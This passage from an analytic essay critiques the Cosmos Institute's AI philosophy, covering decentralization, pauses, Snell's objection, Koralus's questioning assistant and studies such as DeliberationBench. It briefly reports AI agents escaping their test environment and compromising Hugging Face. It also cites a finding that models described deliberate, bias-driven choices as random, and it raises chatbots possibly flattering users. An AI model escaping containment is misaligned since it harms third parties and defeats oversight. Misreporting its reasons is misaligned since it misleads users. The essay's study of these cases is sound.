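Decentralized systems improve when people try many things, drop what fails and copy what works. This requires failures small enough to survive. If one careless developer could release a system that helps somebody start a pandemic, everyone's safety would depend on the least careful developer, and competition would push the others to be less careful too. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Stuart Russell, speaking in New Delhi, said he believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to disarm. He said they can't do it alone because competitors would overtake them and investors would throw them out.

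The institute accepts part of this. In the same essay, it says that thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the security of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), need coordination by or between states. It sees this as a layer above local institutions, like the water court in Valencia that settles disputes between irrigation communities. But it opposes using a single set of rules to break the power of AI companies, and cites Ostrom's argument that cities and countries should cut carbon emissions in parallel without waiting for a global treaty. Emissions are a poor comparison for dangerous AI capabilities. Every tonne of carbon a city doesn't emit reduces the harm a little, but ten careful AI developers may not prevent a catastrophe that an eleventh can cause alone.

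McCord was more dismissive in the 2024 Cosmos Institute launch post, where he rejected a pause as both impossible and unwise. The best-known proposal at the time came from the Future of Life Institute, which had called in 2023 for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. The Decoder reports that its letter had no effect on the industry's pace, which is some evidence for McCord's claim that a pause was impossible. He thought a pause unwise because of what humanity would have lost by pausing before Darwin or Einstein. The comparison with Darwin is weaker support, since Darwin himself waited about twenty years to publish his theory and the delay did not stop biology from developing.

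Two years later, companies began to pause on their own. OpenAI stopped parts of its frontier development in August 2026 after its agents escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company paused training again in September after another escape. Training resumed on 1 October after eleven days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

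Anthropic delayed training its next model without an incident prompting it to. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what it should.

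McCord had rejected a halt across the whole field, which someone would have to impose on developers who disagreed. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped only some of their own work, for a period they chose, while their rivals carried on. So these pauses don't refute him, and a believer in decentralization can welcome them. But they suggest that one company can achieve little alone. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement.

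In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) nearly repeats McCord's line, calling stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet he wants legislation to limit the pace of development, so rejecting a pause doesn't settle how fast development should go. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported that employees of those companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries halt dangerous advances while people can still use current, safe AI.

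In his first Cosmos Institute essay, McCord warned against creating a world-state to deal with risk. An agreement between states falls well short of that, and some of the people asking for government help are the builders whose judgement he wants to rely on. He told a reader in 2026 that he would take it seriously if someone showed him a domain he cares about where decentralization produced a worse outcome, and catastrophic risk is a good candidate for such a domain.

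### Snell's objection

A society that discusses freely and spreads power widely still has to decide what to do. In *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024), the philosopher R. J. Snell argued that McCord's philosophy couldn't help with that decision. He was answering McCord's first essay, which said that reason must "act as an umpire among the various competing views".

Snell argues that an umpire of this kind can check whether each side's case is consistent and work out how to reach a given goal, but can't say which goal to set. Choosing the goal takes what Aquinas called prudence, which needs a substantive account of the human good. Following Alasdair MacIntyre and others, Snell adds that people can reason about the good only from within a tradition, which gives them the ideas they reason with. Someone who reads the great books without a tradition will find that they contradict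 each other and will have no way to rank them. McCord draws on liberalism and science, but in Snell's view both set aside disputes about the good by design, so the "third way" has a procedure but no substantive account of the good. Snell recommends the Aristotelian tradition, though he admits that it won't persuade everyone.

Snell relies heavily on one word in McCord's essay. In the next sentence, McCord says that we should use reason to state each party's position as that party understands it, and then draw on those positions to see further than any of the parties. Aristotle often reasons in much this way. But Snell is right that McCord never spells out in the essay what flourishing consists of.

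The objection has less force against the later texts. The launch post named three values, and in 2026 McCord called them "substantive commitments". An institute that puts autonomy ahead of convenience has chosen an end. But the pillars mostly concern how people should choose rather than what is worth choosing. For example, a builder deciding whether to make an AI companion for lonely people can infer from the pillars that she shouldn't manipulate her users, trap them or shield them from criticism of the product. Before she starts, she probably also needs to know whether friendship with software is a poor substitute for friendship with people, and she can't infer that from the pillars.

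McCord does have a fairly thick account of the good. In the 2026 Cosmos Institute post, he says that people are here to exercise judgement, form character, build institutions, love particular people and deliberate about the good. He also calls it a disaster that schools teach children that no life is higher than another. Snell would recognise much of this, but McCord hasn't made it a pillar, presumably because he wants people to find their own path. Liberals set aside disputes about the good partly because people had been killing each other over them, and Snell doesn't explain how a company whose users belong to every tradition should build for all of them.

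### Why these values and not China's?

A reader named Turner Halle pressed McCord on this in 2026. Halle pointed out that China's AI strategy is also explicit and philosophical, and asked what makes the institute's values more than a well-packaged preference.

McCord answered that the pillars matter mainly as the conditions for having a moral doctrine, and less as a doctrine themselves. Confucianism, Christianity or Marxism has legitimate force over a person only if she can genuinely endorse it, which means reflecting on it and making it her own. That takes autonomy, so autonomy comes first even for people whose doctrine ranks it low. For example, McCord thinks utilitarianism dissolves individual judgement into a total, but a utilitarian still had to use his own judgement to adopt it.

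He defends the other two pillars by arguing that people make mistakes. A system that suppresses truth-seeking can't find out where it is wrong, and decentralization keeps any one mistake from spreading everywhere. He therefore expects China's approach to prove brittle, though he calls this "a bet, not a proof".

The argument for autonomy conflates commitment with obligation. Nobody can be committed to honesty without in some sense endorsing it, but a swindler who has never endorsed honesty is still obliged not to cheat. McCord could reply that the swindler is at least able to endorse honesty. That ability may be why we can blame him, but cheating is wrong because of what it does to his victims.

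One of McCord's hard cases shows the same gap. In the Ash'ari tradition of Islamic theology, an act is right because God commands it, and human reason doesn't discover its rightness independently. McCord replies that someone who freely chooses submission is doing something categorically different from someone who never had the choice. An Ash'ari theologian could agree and still hold that the command binds both people.

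McCord also considers a collectivist who puts social harmony first on the grounds that no individual life goes well outside a stable order. He thinks this is partly right, but says harmony is imposed on people unless they can help judge its terms. The collectivist could let people help judge those terms and still rank harmony above autonomy. She could also use McCord's own reasoning. If autonomy comes first because endorsement requires it, then social order has a claim to come before autonomy, since few people learn to reflect during a civil war. McCord therefore needs some other reason to rank one precondition above another.

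Even if endorsement requires autonomy, it doesn't follow that anyone should promote autonomy. Thinking requires oxygen, but more oxygen isn't always better. Endorsing a way of life takes some ability to reflect, which is less than the cultivated capacity to deliberate well that the institute promotes under this pillar. A woman who enters a convent after long thought has used her autonomy to choose a life with less of it, and her endorsement is as genuine as anyone's. McCord anticipates the objection that autonomy might be only instrumentally necessary. He replies that other goods become moral goods for a person only if she can take them on as her own, but this repeats his original premise.

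His argument does count against AI that manipulates people or leaves them unable to reflect, because neither allows real endorsement. But it gives no reason to build a chatbot that makes its users deliberate more than they want to. To justify such a chatbot, McCord needs Mill's view that exercising judgement is part of living well, which is the kind of claim about the human good that Snell asked for.

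### When the pillars conflict

Another reader asked whether the pillars apply to states. McCord replied with the example of Johann Gottlieb Fichte, the German philosopher who extended Kant's idea of autonomy from persons to nations. On Fichte's view, a people that can't determine its own way of life is as unfree as a person directed by someone else. By McCord's account, Fichte ended up claiming a unique historical mission for Germany and advocating a closed, self-sufficient state and the exclusion of those who didn't fit. McCord concludes that the pillars are needed together, because without truth-seeking autonomy becomes self-righteousness, and without decentralization it becomes domination.

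Fichte's mistake seems to come earlier, in treating a nation as one mind. When a nation determines its own form of life, some of its members decide for the rest. Open debate and local government would limit the damage, but they wouldn't make the nation's autonomy the same good as a person's. McCord says that the autonomy pillar has a national analogue. But some communities have a form of life that involves suppressing their own members' autonomy, and he admits that respect for the community then conflicts with respect for the member.

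His answer is to make room for Tocqueville's middle layers, the congregations, firms and local bodies between the individual and the state. These help against an oppressive state, but a congregation can also oppress its own members. The institute credits Tocqueville with seeing that pressure to conform can make a decentralized community unfree. It also counts the freedom to leave among the marks of a good institution, but a child who has never heard of another way of life can hardly use that freedom.

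A strict religious community might ask an AI company for a school tutor that never mentions an argument against the community's doctrine. A decentralist would grant the request, while someone who cared most about truth-seeking would refuse it. Autonomy gives both the parents and the children a claim. Since McCord treats autonomy as the basis of every moral commitment, he should probably side with the children and want the company to refuse. But that refusal would impose one company's idea of what a person is on every school that depends on its model, and he defends decentralization partly to stop a few companies from having that power.

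## How the institute expects philosophy to reach AI systems

The Cosmos Institute has no chatbot of its own, so its ideas have to reach users through other people. Its programmes imply that this happens in four steps. Reading and discussion turn technologists into philosopher-builders, who then make prototypes, companies and research. This work changes the products and laboratories that millions of people depend on, and those products then strengthen their users' judgement. Any step can succeed without leading to the next. For example, a seminar can change someone who then builds nothing, or someone may build a good prototype that nobody uses.

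### From philosophy to law to code

At its launch, the Cosmos Institute said that America's founders had created a "philosophy-to-law pipeline" and that AI now needs a "philosophy-to-code pipeline". Harry Law told Form Ventures that the ideas of Locke, Montesquieu and Smith became the basis of constitutions within a generation or two. But Locke's ideas took about a century, from the publication of his *Two Treatises of Government* in 1689 to the American constitutional convention in 1787. That delay is discouraging for anyone who wants to influence AI while it is still taking shape.

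The analogy also leaves out what gave the principles their force. State conventions ratified the Constitution, courts interpret it, and officials must follow it even if they dislike it. A principle in an AI product applies only to that product, and the company can remove it in the next update. Law also describes the early modern thinkers as theorists whose ideas other people put into practice, which is another reason to doubt that one person must be both philosopher and builder.

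McCord gave Green three more recent precedents. Cambridge's Mathematical Tripos, a course in theoretical mathematics, produced people whose theories helped make the second industrial revolution possible. The MIT Radiation Laboratory turned physicists into inventors who helped win the Second World War. The University of Chicago turned economists into reformers who helped to free markets on five continents.

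These cases show that training theorists can have large practical effects, but not how often it does, because McCord chose them for having succeeded. Estimating the odds would require counting the forgotten institutions that tried to do the same. The successes also had help that the institute lacks. The Radiation Laboratory worked on a defined problem, radar, for a wartime government that paid for the work and used the results. Chicago's economists needed governments to adopt their advice, and in the best-known case, Chile, that government was a dictatorship. In both cases the state put the ideas into practice, which is a difficulty for an institute that wants change to come from below.

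Harvey Mudd College in California is a less flattering comparison. Brake, who teaches there, calls it the purest institutional expression of the ideal in American higher education in *Cultivating Philosopher-Builders*. Its students take humanities courses throughout their technical degrees. Yet Brake admits that some of them still aim for a six-figure job at a big technology company and merely endure those courses. He has often failed to combine humanities and technical teaching himself, because it is hard to raise deep questions with students who are trying to debug a microcontroller. This is one teacher's testimony, but he wants the idea to work, and his college teaches its students for years, while many of the institute's participants are there only for a seminar or a 90-day grant.

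### The programmes

The seminars are meant to develop philosopher-builders. McCord told Green that the one at Oxford takes graduate students, about half from computer science and half from philosophy. In a session on collective intelligence, the students read Mill on how people correct shared errors, then hear from the head of collective intelligence at Midjourney, an AI company. The Cosmos Institute also lists Google DeepMind, the Aspen Institute and St. John's College among its partners for events. McCord put the audience for its videos at 750,000 subscribers. Neither attendance nor subscriptions can show that the programmes develop philosopher-builders, since the people who sign up probably cared about such questions already.

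Grants pay for the prototypes. McCord gave the range as $2,000 to $10,000 in October 2025, when he counted 100 projects in the previous year. The institute's *Cosmos Grants* page now lists a typical range of $1,000 to $10,000 and gives grantees 90 days to build a working prototype. The institute runs one track, on truth-seeking, with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group. That track has a pool of $1 million in cash and computing credits. The largest cohort so far has 80 grantees, according to the institute's *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees*.

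Longer projects go to fellows and to the Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab) at Oxford. Fellowships last up to a year and pay $75,000 a year pro rata, according to the Cosmos Institute's *Research & Fellowships* page. The lab, which the institute announced in September 2024, is meant to turn philosophical principles into open-source software. Cosmos Holdings, the institute's for-profit sister company, is supposed to help ideas become businesses.

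The second link, from builders to what they build, has the best evidence. Grantees have published at major machine-learning conferences. Cheng-Wei Hu turned a tool that converts text into diagrams into a learning app called Wondering, which reached number two on Product Hunt, a site that ranks new products. But $10,000 rarely pays for a whole company or research project. One grantee's tool for studying how people learn together also formed part of her PhD at MIT. It is unclear whether grantees would have finished such projects without the money. Comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed out would help to show this.

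### Why build instead of regulate?

In 2026 a reader asked McCord about a coalition of left and right in favour of sensible regulation. He replied in the Cosmos Institute post that he liked the coalition but not its proposed aim. He called the EU's AI Act "doctor-induced illness", a cure that does harm. He would rather the coalition asked what to build, fund and teach. He also fears that once AI divides the parties, people will argue only about how much to regulate it. He has a point about the limits of law, since banning manipulative chatbots isn't enough to get good ones designed.

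The institute relies on builders, but the worst builders won't attend a philosophy seminar. When the Pew Research Center asked experts whether people would have more control over technology by 2035, many of the doubters said that powerful interests have little incentive to honour human agency. Others thought that people value convenience and will go on letting opaque systems decide for them. Companies already sell that convenience. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* describes Moot, an app in which five AI personas debate a user's life choices and vote on them. A law can bind even a developer who has no interest in philosophy. McCord's own favourite precedent is the work of the American founders, who divided power by law because they didn't expect every official to be wise.

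Building and regulating can also help each other. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), a study that the institute helped to fund, points out that EU law already restricts harmful manipulation by AI. To enforce that rule, a regulator needs some way to tell harmful influence from ordinary influence, and the study tries to provide one.

### Koralus and the pension plan

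Philipp Koralus, the philosopher who directs the HAI Lab, set out the institute's most detailed design for an AI system in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (April 2025). He begins by arguing that modern life presents people with more decisions than they can handle well. People who refuse AI's help may lose agency, especially when their competitors accept it, but those who accept it may lose autonomy, because the priorities behind their choices increasingly come from someone else.

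One apparent way out is the nudge, a change in how options are presented that shifts what people choose without removing any option. In Koralus's example, an employer can enrol everyone in a pension plan and let them opt out, or enrol nobody and let them opt in. More people end up in the plan under the first arrangement. Requiring each employee to choose isn't neutral either, because it makes them deal with a form before they can carry on, and the wording or order of the answers may still favour one. Sunstein concludes that nudges are inevitable, so objecting to them in general is pointless.

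Koralus replies that framing effects are rarer than popular books suggest. Experienced traders, for example, are less prone to overvalue things because they own them. He also cites a 2022 analysis that found no evidence that nudging works after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. So for many choices, several ways of putting the question will produce roughly the same answers. He adds that a frame needn't have a designer. Many old cities grew without a plan, and it would be odd to call the result urban planning. Sunstein's idea of choice architecture, however, is so broad that it includes things nobody designed, such as a romantic moon.

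This reply answers the claim that all influences are equivalent to planned ones. It hardly addresses the pension form, which somebody has to write, and it addresses an AI assistant even less, because a company always trains the assistant and decides how it should respond. The point about publication bias is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because if nudges hardly work, they are a weak basis for the "soft totalitarianism" that Koralus fears. He could answer that AI nudges will be stronger because they are personal and constant, which is plausible but needs its own evidence.

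His argument about learning is better. Like Hayek in his work on dispersed knowledge, he thinks markets and science succeed because many people try things and adjust to the results. A default should therefore leave people able to adapt when the world changes. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could expect a final-salary pension and sensibly gave it little thought. After pension reforms, not thinking about it left them badly prepared. A default that puts everyone's savings into index funds could have a similar effect. If privately owned AI companies captured most of the economy's gains, funds that hold only listed companies would miss them, and savers used to the default might not react.

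Pensions are hard to learn about by trial and error, though, because a saver discovers at 65 whether she chose well and can't try again. An employer can change a default for the whole workforce at once. Koralus shows that defaults have a hidden drawback, but he doesn't show that it is worse than many people saving too little.

He also objects to Sunstein's hope that AI could tailor nudges to each person. Everyone sees the same warning label on a sugary drink and can argue about it. If an AI system shows each person a different warning, or none, citizens have no shared experience to argue about, and whoever controls the system becomes harder to hold to account.

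### An assistant that asks questions

Koralus wants AI to work more like a philosophy tutor. Suppose a student believes that knowledge is justified true belief. Her tutor asks about a man who forms a true belief about the time by looking at a stopped watch that happens to be right. Most people say he doesn't know the time, and many then give up the definition. The tutor raised the question, but a student who changes her mind this way does so by her own judgment, so Koralus counts the new view as hers.

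He calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if it would survive an appropriate range of questions. Nobody has to ask them all, since doing so would lead to paralysis. For example, someone who has stocked his fridge with care, rather than with cake and champagne, can eat what he finds there without questioning it, because the choice would hold up if he thought about his health or the cost.

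An "inquiry complex" is the structured set of questions a community has learned to ask about a subject. For a pension, it might cover fees, debts and the years left until retirement. Koralus's assistant would hold such sets for many subjects, adapt them to the user and the communities she wants to join, and help her reach a stable judgement with little effort. Because the assistant would have access to her unfinished thoughts, Koralus wants stricter privacy than free speech requires. The user would own the system, so that no company or government could change its questions without her permission. It would resist tampering and learn from other people's assistants when their owners agreed. Users could replace its parts and buy rival sets of questions in a market.

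McCord told Green that nudges make people's paths converge, while an inquiry complex opens them up. But choosing which questions to ask is also a nudge by the usual definition, since it can change what people choose without removing an option. One pension assistant might ask an employee what she will live on at 85. Another might ask how she would pay for a new boiler next month if her savings were locked away. Both questions are fair, but the first encourages her to put more into her pension and the second encourages her to put in less.

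Koralus concedes much of this. He imagines a food-delivery app asking a hurried customer whether he has seen what is most popular nearby. The customer then chooses his dinner out of fear of missing out, a reason he would reject if he stopped to think. Because asking questions doesn't guarantee autonomy, Koralus requires that the assistant itself seek the truth and aim at judgements the user would keep. He also accepts that a tutor's opinions guide which questions the tutor raises.

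Questioning is still a more respectful kind of nudge than setting a default, because a default works on people who never think about it, whereas a good question makes them think and lets them disagree. How respectful it is depends on whether the user would still hold her judgement after hearing the questions the assistant left out, and a novice can't easily tell what those are. A market may not help her, because sets of questions that flatter their buyers could sell best. Koralus's own complaint about Sunstein also applies to personalization, since outsiders will struggle to notice a slant if every user gets different questions. Publishing the sets would help, at least where they don't contain private information.

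### What researchers have tested

Koralus's paper reports no trial of such an assistant. DeliberationBench, the fullest published test from the grants, examines whether chatbots change people's political opinions in a good way. To avoid deciding which opinions are right, Hewitt and colleagues use deliberative polls as their standard. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses policies in small groups. Researchers record the participants' opinions before and after.

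Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each of them to one of six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed a policy topic, and the rest discussed travel. Across 12 topics, the researchers measured opinions on 65 proposals that earlier deliberative polls had covered. About 44% of those who discussed policy said that the conversation had changed their views. The policy group's opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls. The travel group showed no such pattern, so discussing policy seems to have caused the shift.

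The polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans about 0.3 points closer together on average, but the chatbots didn't. The researchers suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than a political opponent would, but they didn't test this. They also warn that a chatbot could move opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll by quite different means. This is the study's main limitation as evidence about autonomy, because someone who weighs the arguments and someone who simply believes the chatbot can end up with the same opinion.

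The study tested ordinary commercial chatbots from 2025, none of them designed by a philosopher-builder. They did fairly well, which is mild evidence against McCord's fears, at least for ten-minute conversations about policy.

Priori comes closer to the institute's ideal. Steven Molotnikov built it to reveal the choices behind an AI answer, such as its tone, emphasis and the values it assumes. Users can adjust these with controls beside the text. The Cosmos Institute says he and another grantee, Cathy Fang, are studying Priori's effects on autonomy, but gives no results yet.

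*Value Leakage* (2026) shows that the problem Priori addresses is real. It found that models' answers almost never disclosed that a bias had swayed a choice. In some cases a model's working notes showed that it had picked an option deliberately, but its answer described the pick as random. If a tool like Priori relies on a model to list its own assumptions, the list may therefore omit the ones that matter most. A good trial would plant a known bias in the model and see whether users found it.

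Other evidence for the fourth link, from products to better judgement, comes from the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which began as the British government's nudge unit. BIT's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) tested 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. In a scenario about choosing a meeting room, one form of AI help reduced the sunk-cost bias, the tendency to stick with something because one has already paid for it. The study also found that AI can supply a plausible but wrong reason for a bad choice, depending on its design and the bias involved, which supports the institute's belief that design matters. But the survey took a median of seven and a half minutes, so it can't show whether anyone's judgement improved permanently. Some newer Cosmos grants could come closer to showing this, including one for a field study of when a personal AI returns people to their own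 questions.

### Has any of this changed deployed systems?

The third link, from prototypes to widely used products, has the weakest evidence. Law gave Form Ventures several early signs of philosophy turning into code, including Constitutional AI (Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles), Community Notes, and Meta's Llama 3, a model whose weights anyone can download. All three appeared before the institute launched, so they show that principles can reach products without its help.

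The Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants are back!* says that early prototypes have become "adopted benchmarks" and demonstrations for frontier laboratories, but it doesn't say who adopted the benchmarks. The announcement of the 80 grantees says that medical trials have used research backed by the institute, but it doesn't name the trials.

The Cosmos Institute has contact with the AI laboratories. In June 2026 it named eight senior research fellows, including two from Google DeepMind and one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It wants them to connect philosophical questions to technical choices, and it expects them to shape its research agenda, so the laboratories may also influence the institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and a founding fellow of the institute, gave the HAI Lab's annual lecture this year on keeping mental autonomy, according to the Institute for Ethics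 in AI's *2026 Cosmos HAI Lab Lecture with Jack Clark, Co-founder of Anthropic*. Clark evidently shares McCord's concern, but his lecture doesn't show that any product has changed.

Even if AI systems changed in the way the institute hopes, it would be hard to show that the institute was responsible. Mohammad, Detrow and Yu (2026) report in *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* that a growing number of laboratories employ philosophers. The companies have their own reasons to do so, since they must decide how their models should behave. If a company released an assistant that asked users more questions, the idea could have come from its own staff, from customers or from Koralus. Convincing evidence would be a design document or an engineer's account that linked a particular change to a particular Cosmos project.

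Commercial incentives may also stop good prototypes from spreading. McCord told Green about a HAI Lab fellow who used to lead a research team at OpenAI and wanted to study how machines can help people cultivate virtue. McCord said that nobody could really make a business case for the question. That is a good reason for a charity to fund it, but it casts doubt on his claim that philosopher-builders' products can be both profitable and good. He could reply that donors often pay for early research that companies later profit from. But companies can profit only if customers want the result, and customers may not realize they need it. The Next Web reports a study by Wharton researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which participants accepted incorrect AI answers about 80% of the time. People who don't notice that an answer is wrong have little reason to pay for an assistant that makes them check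 it.
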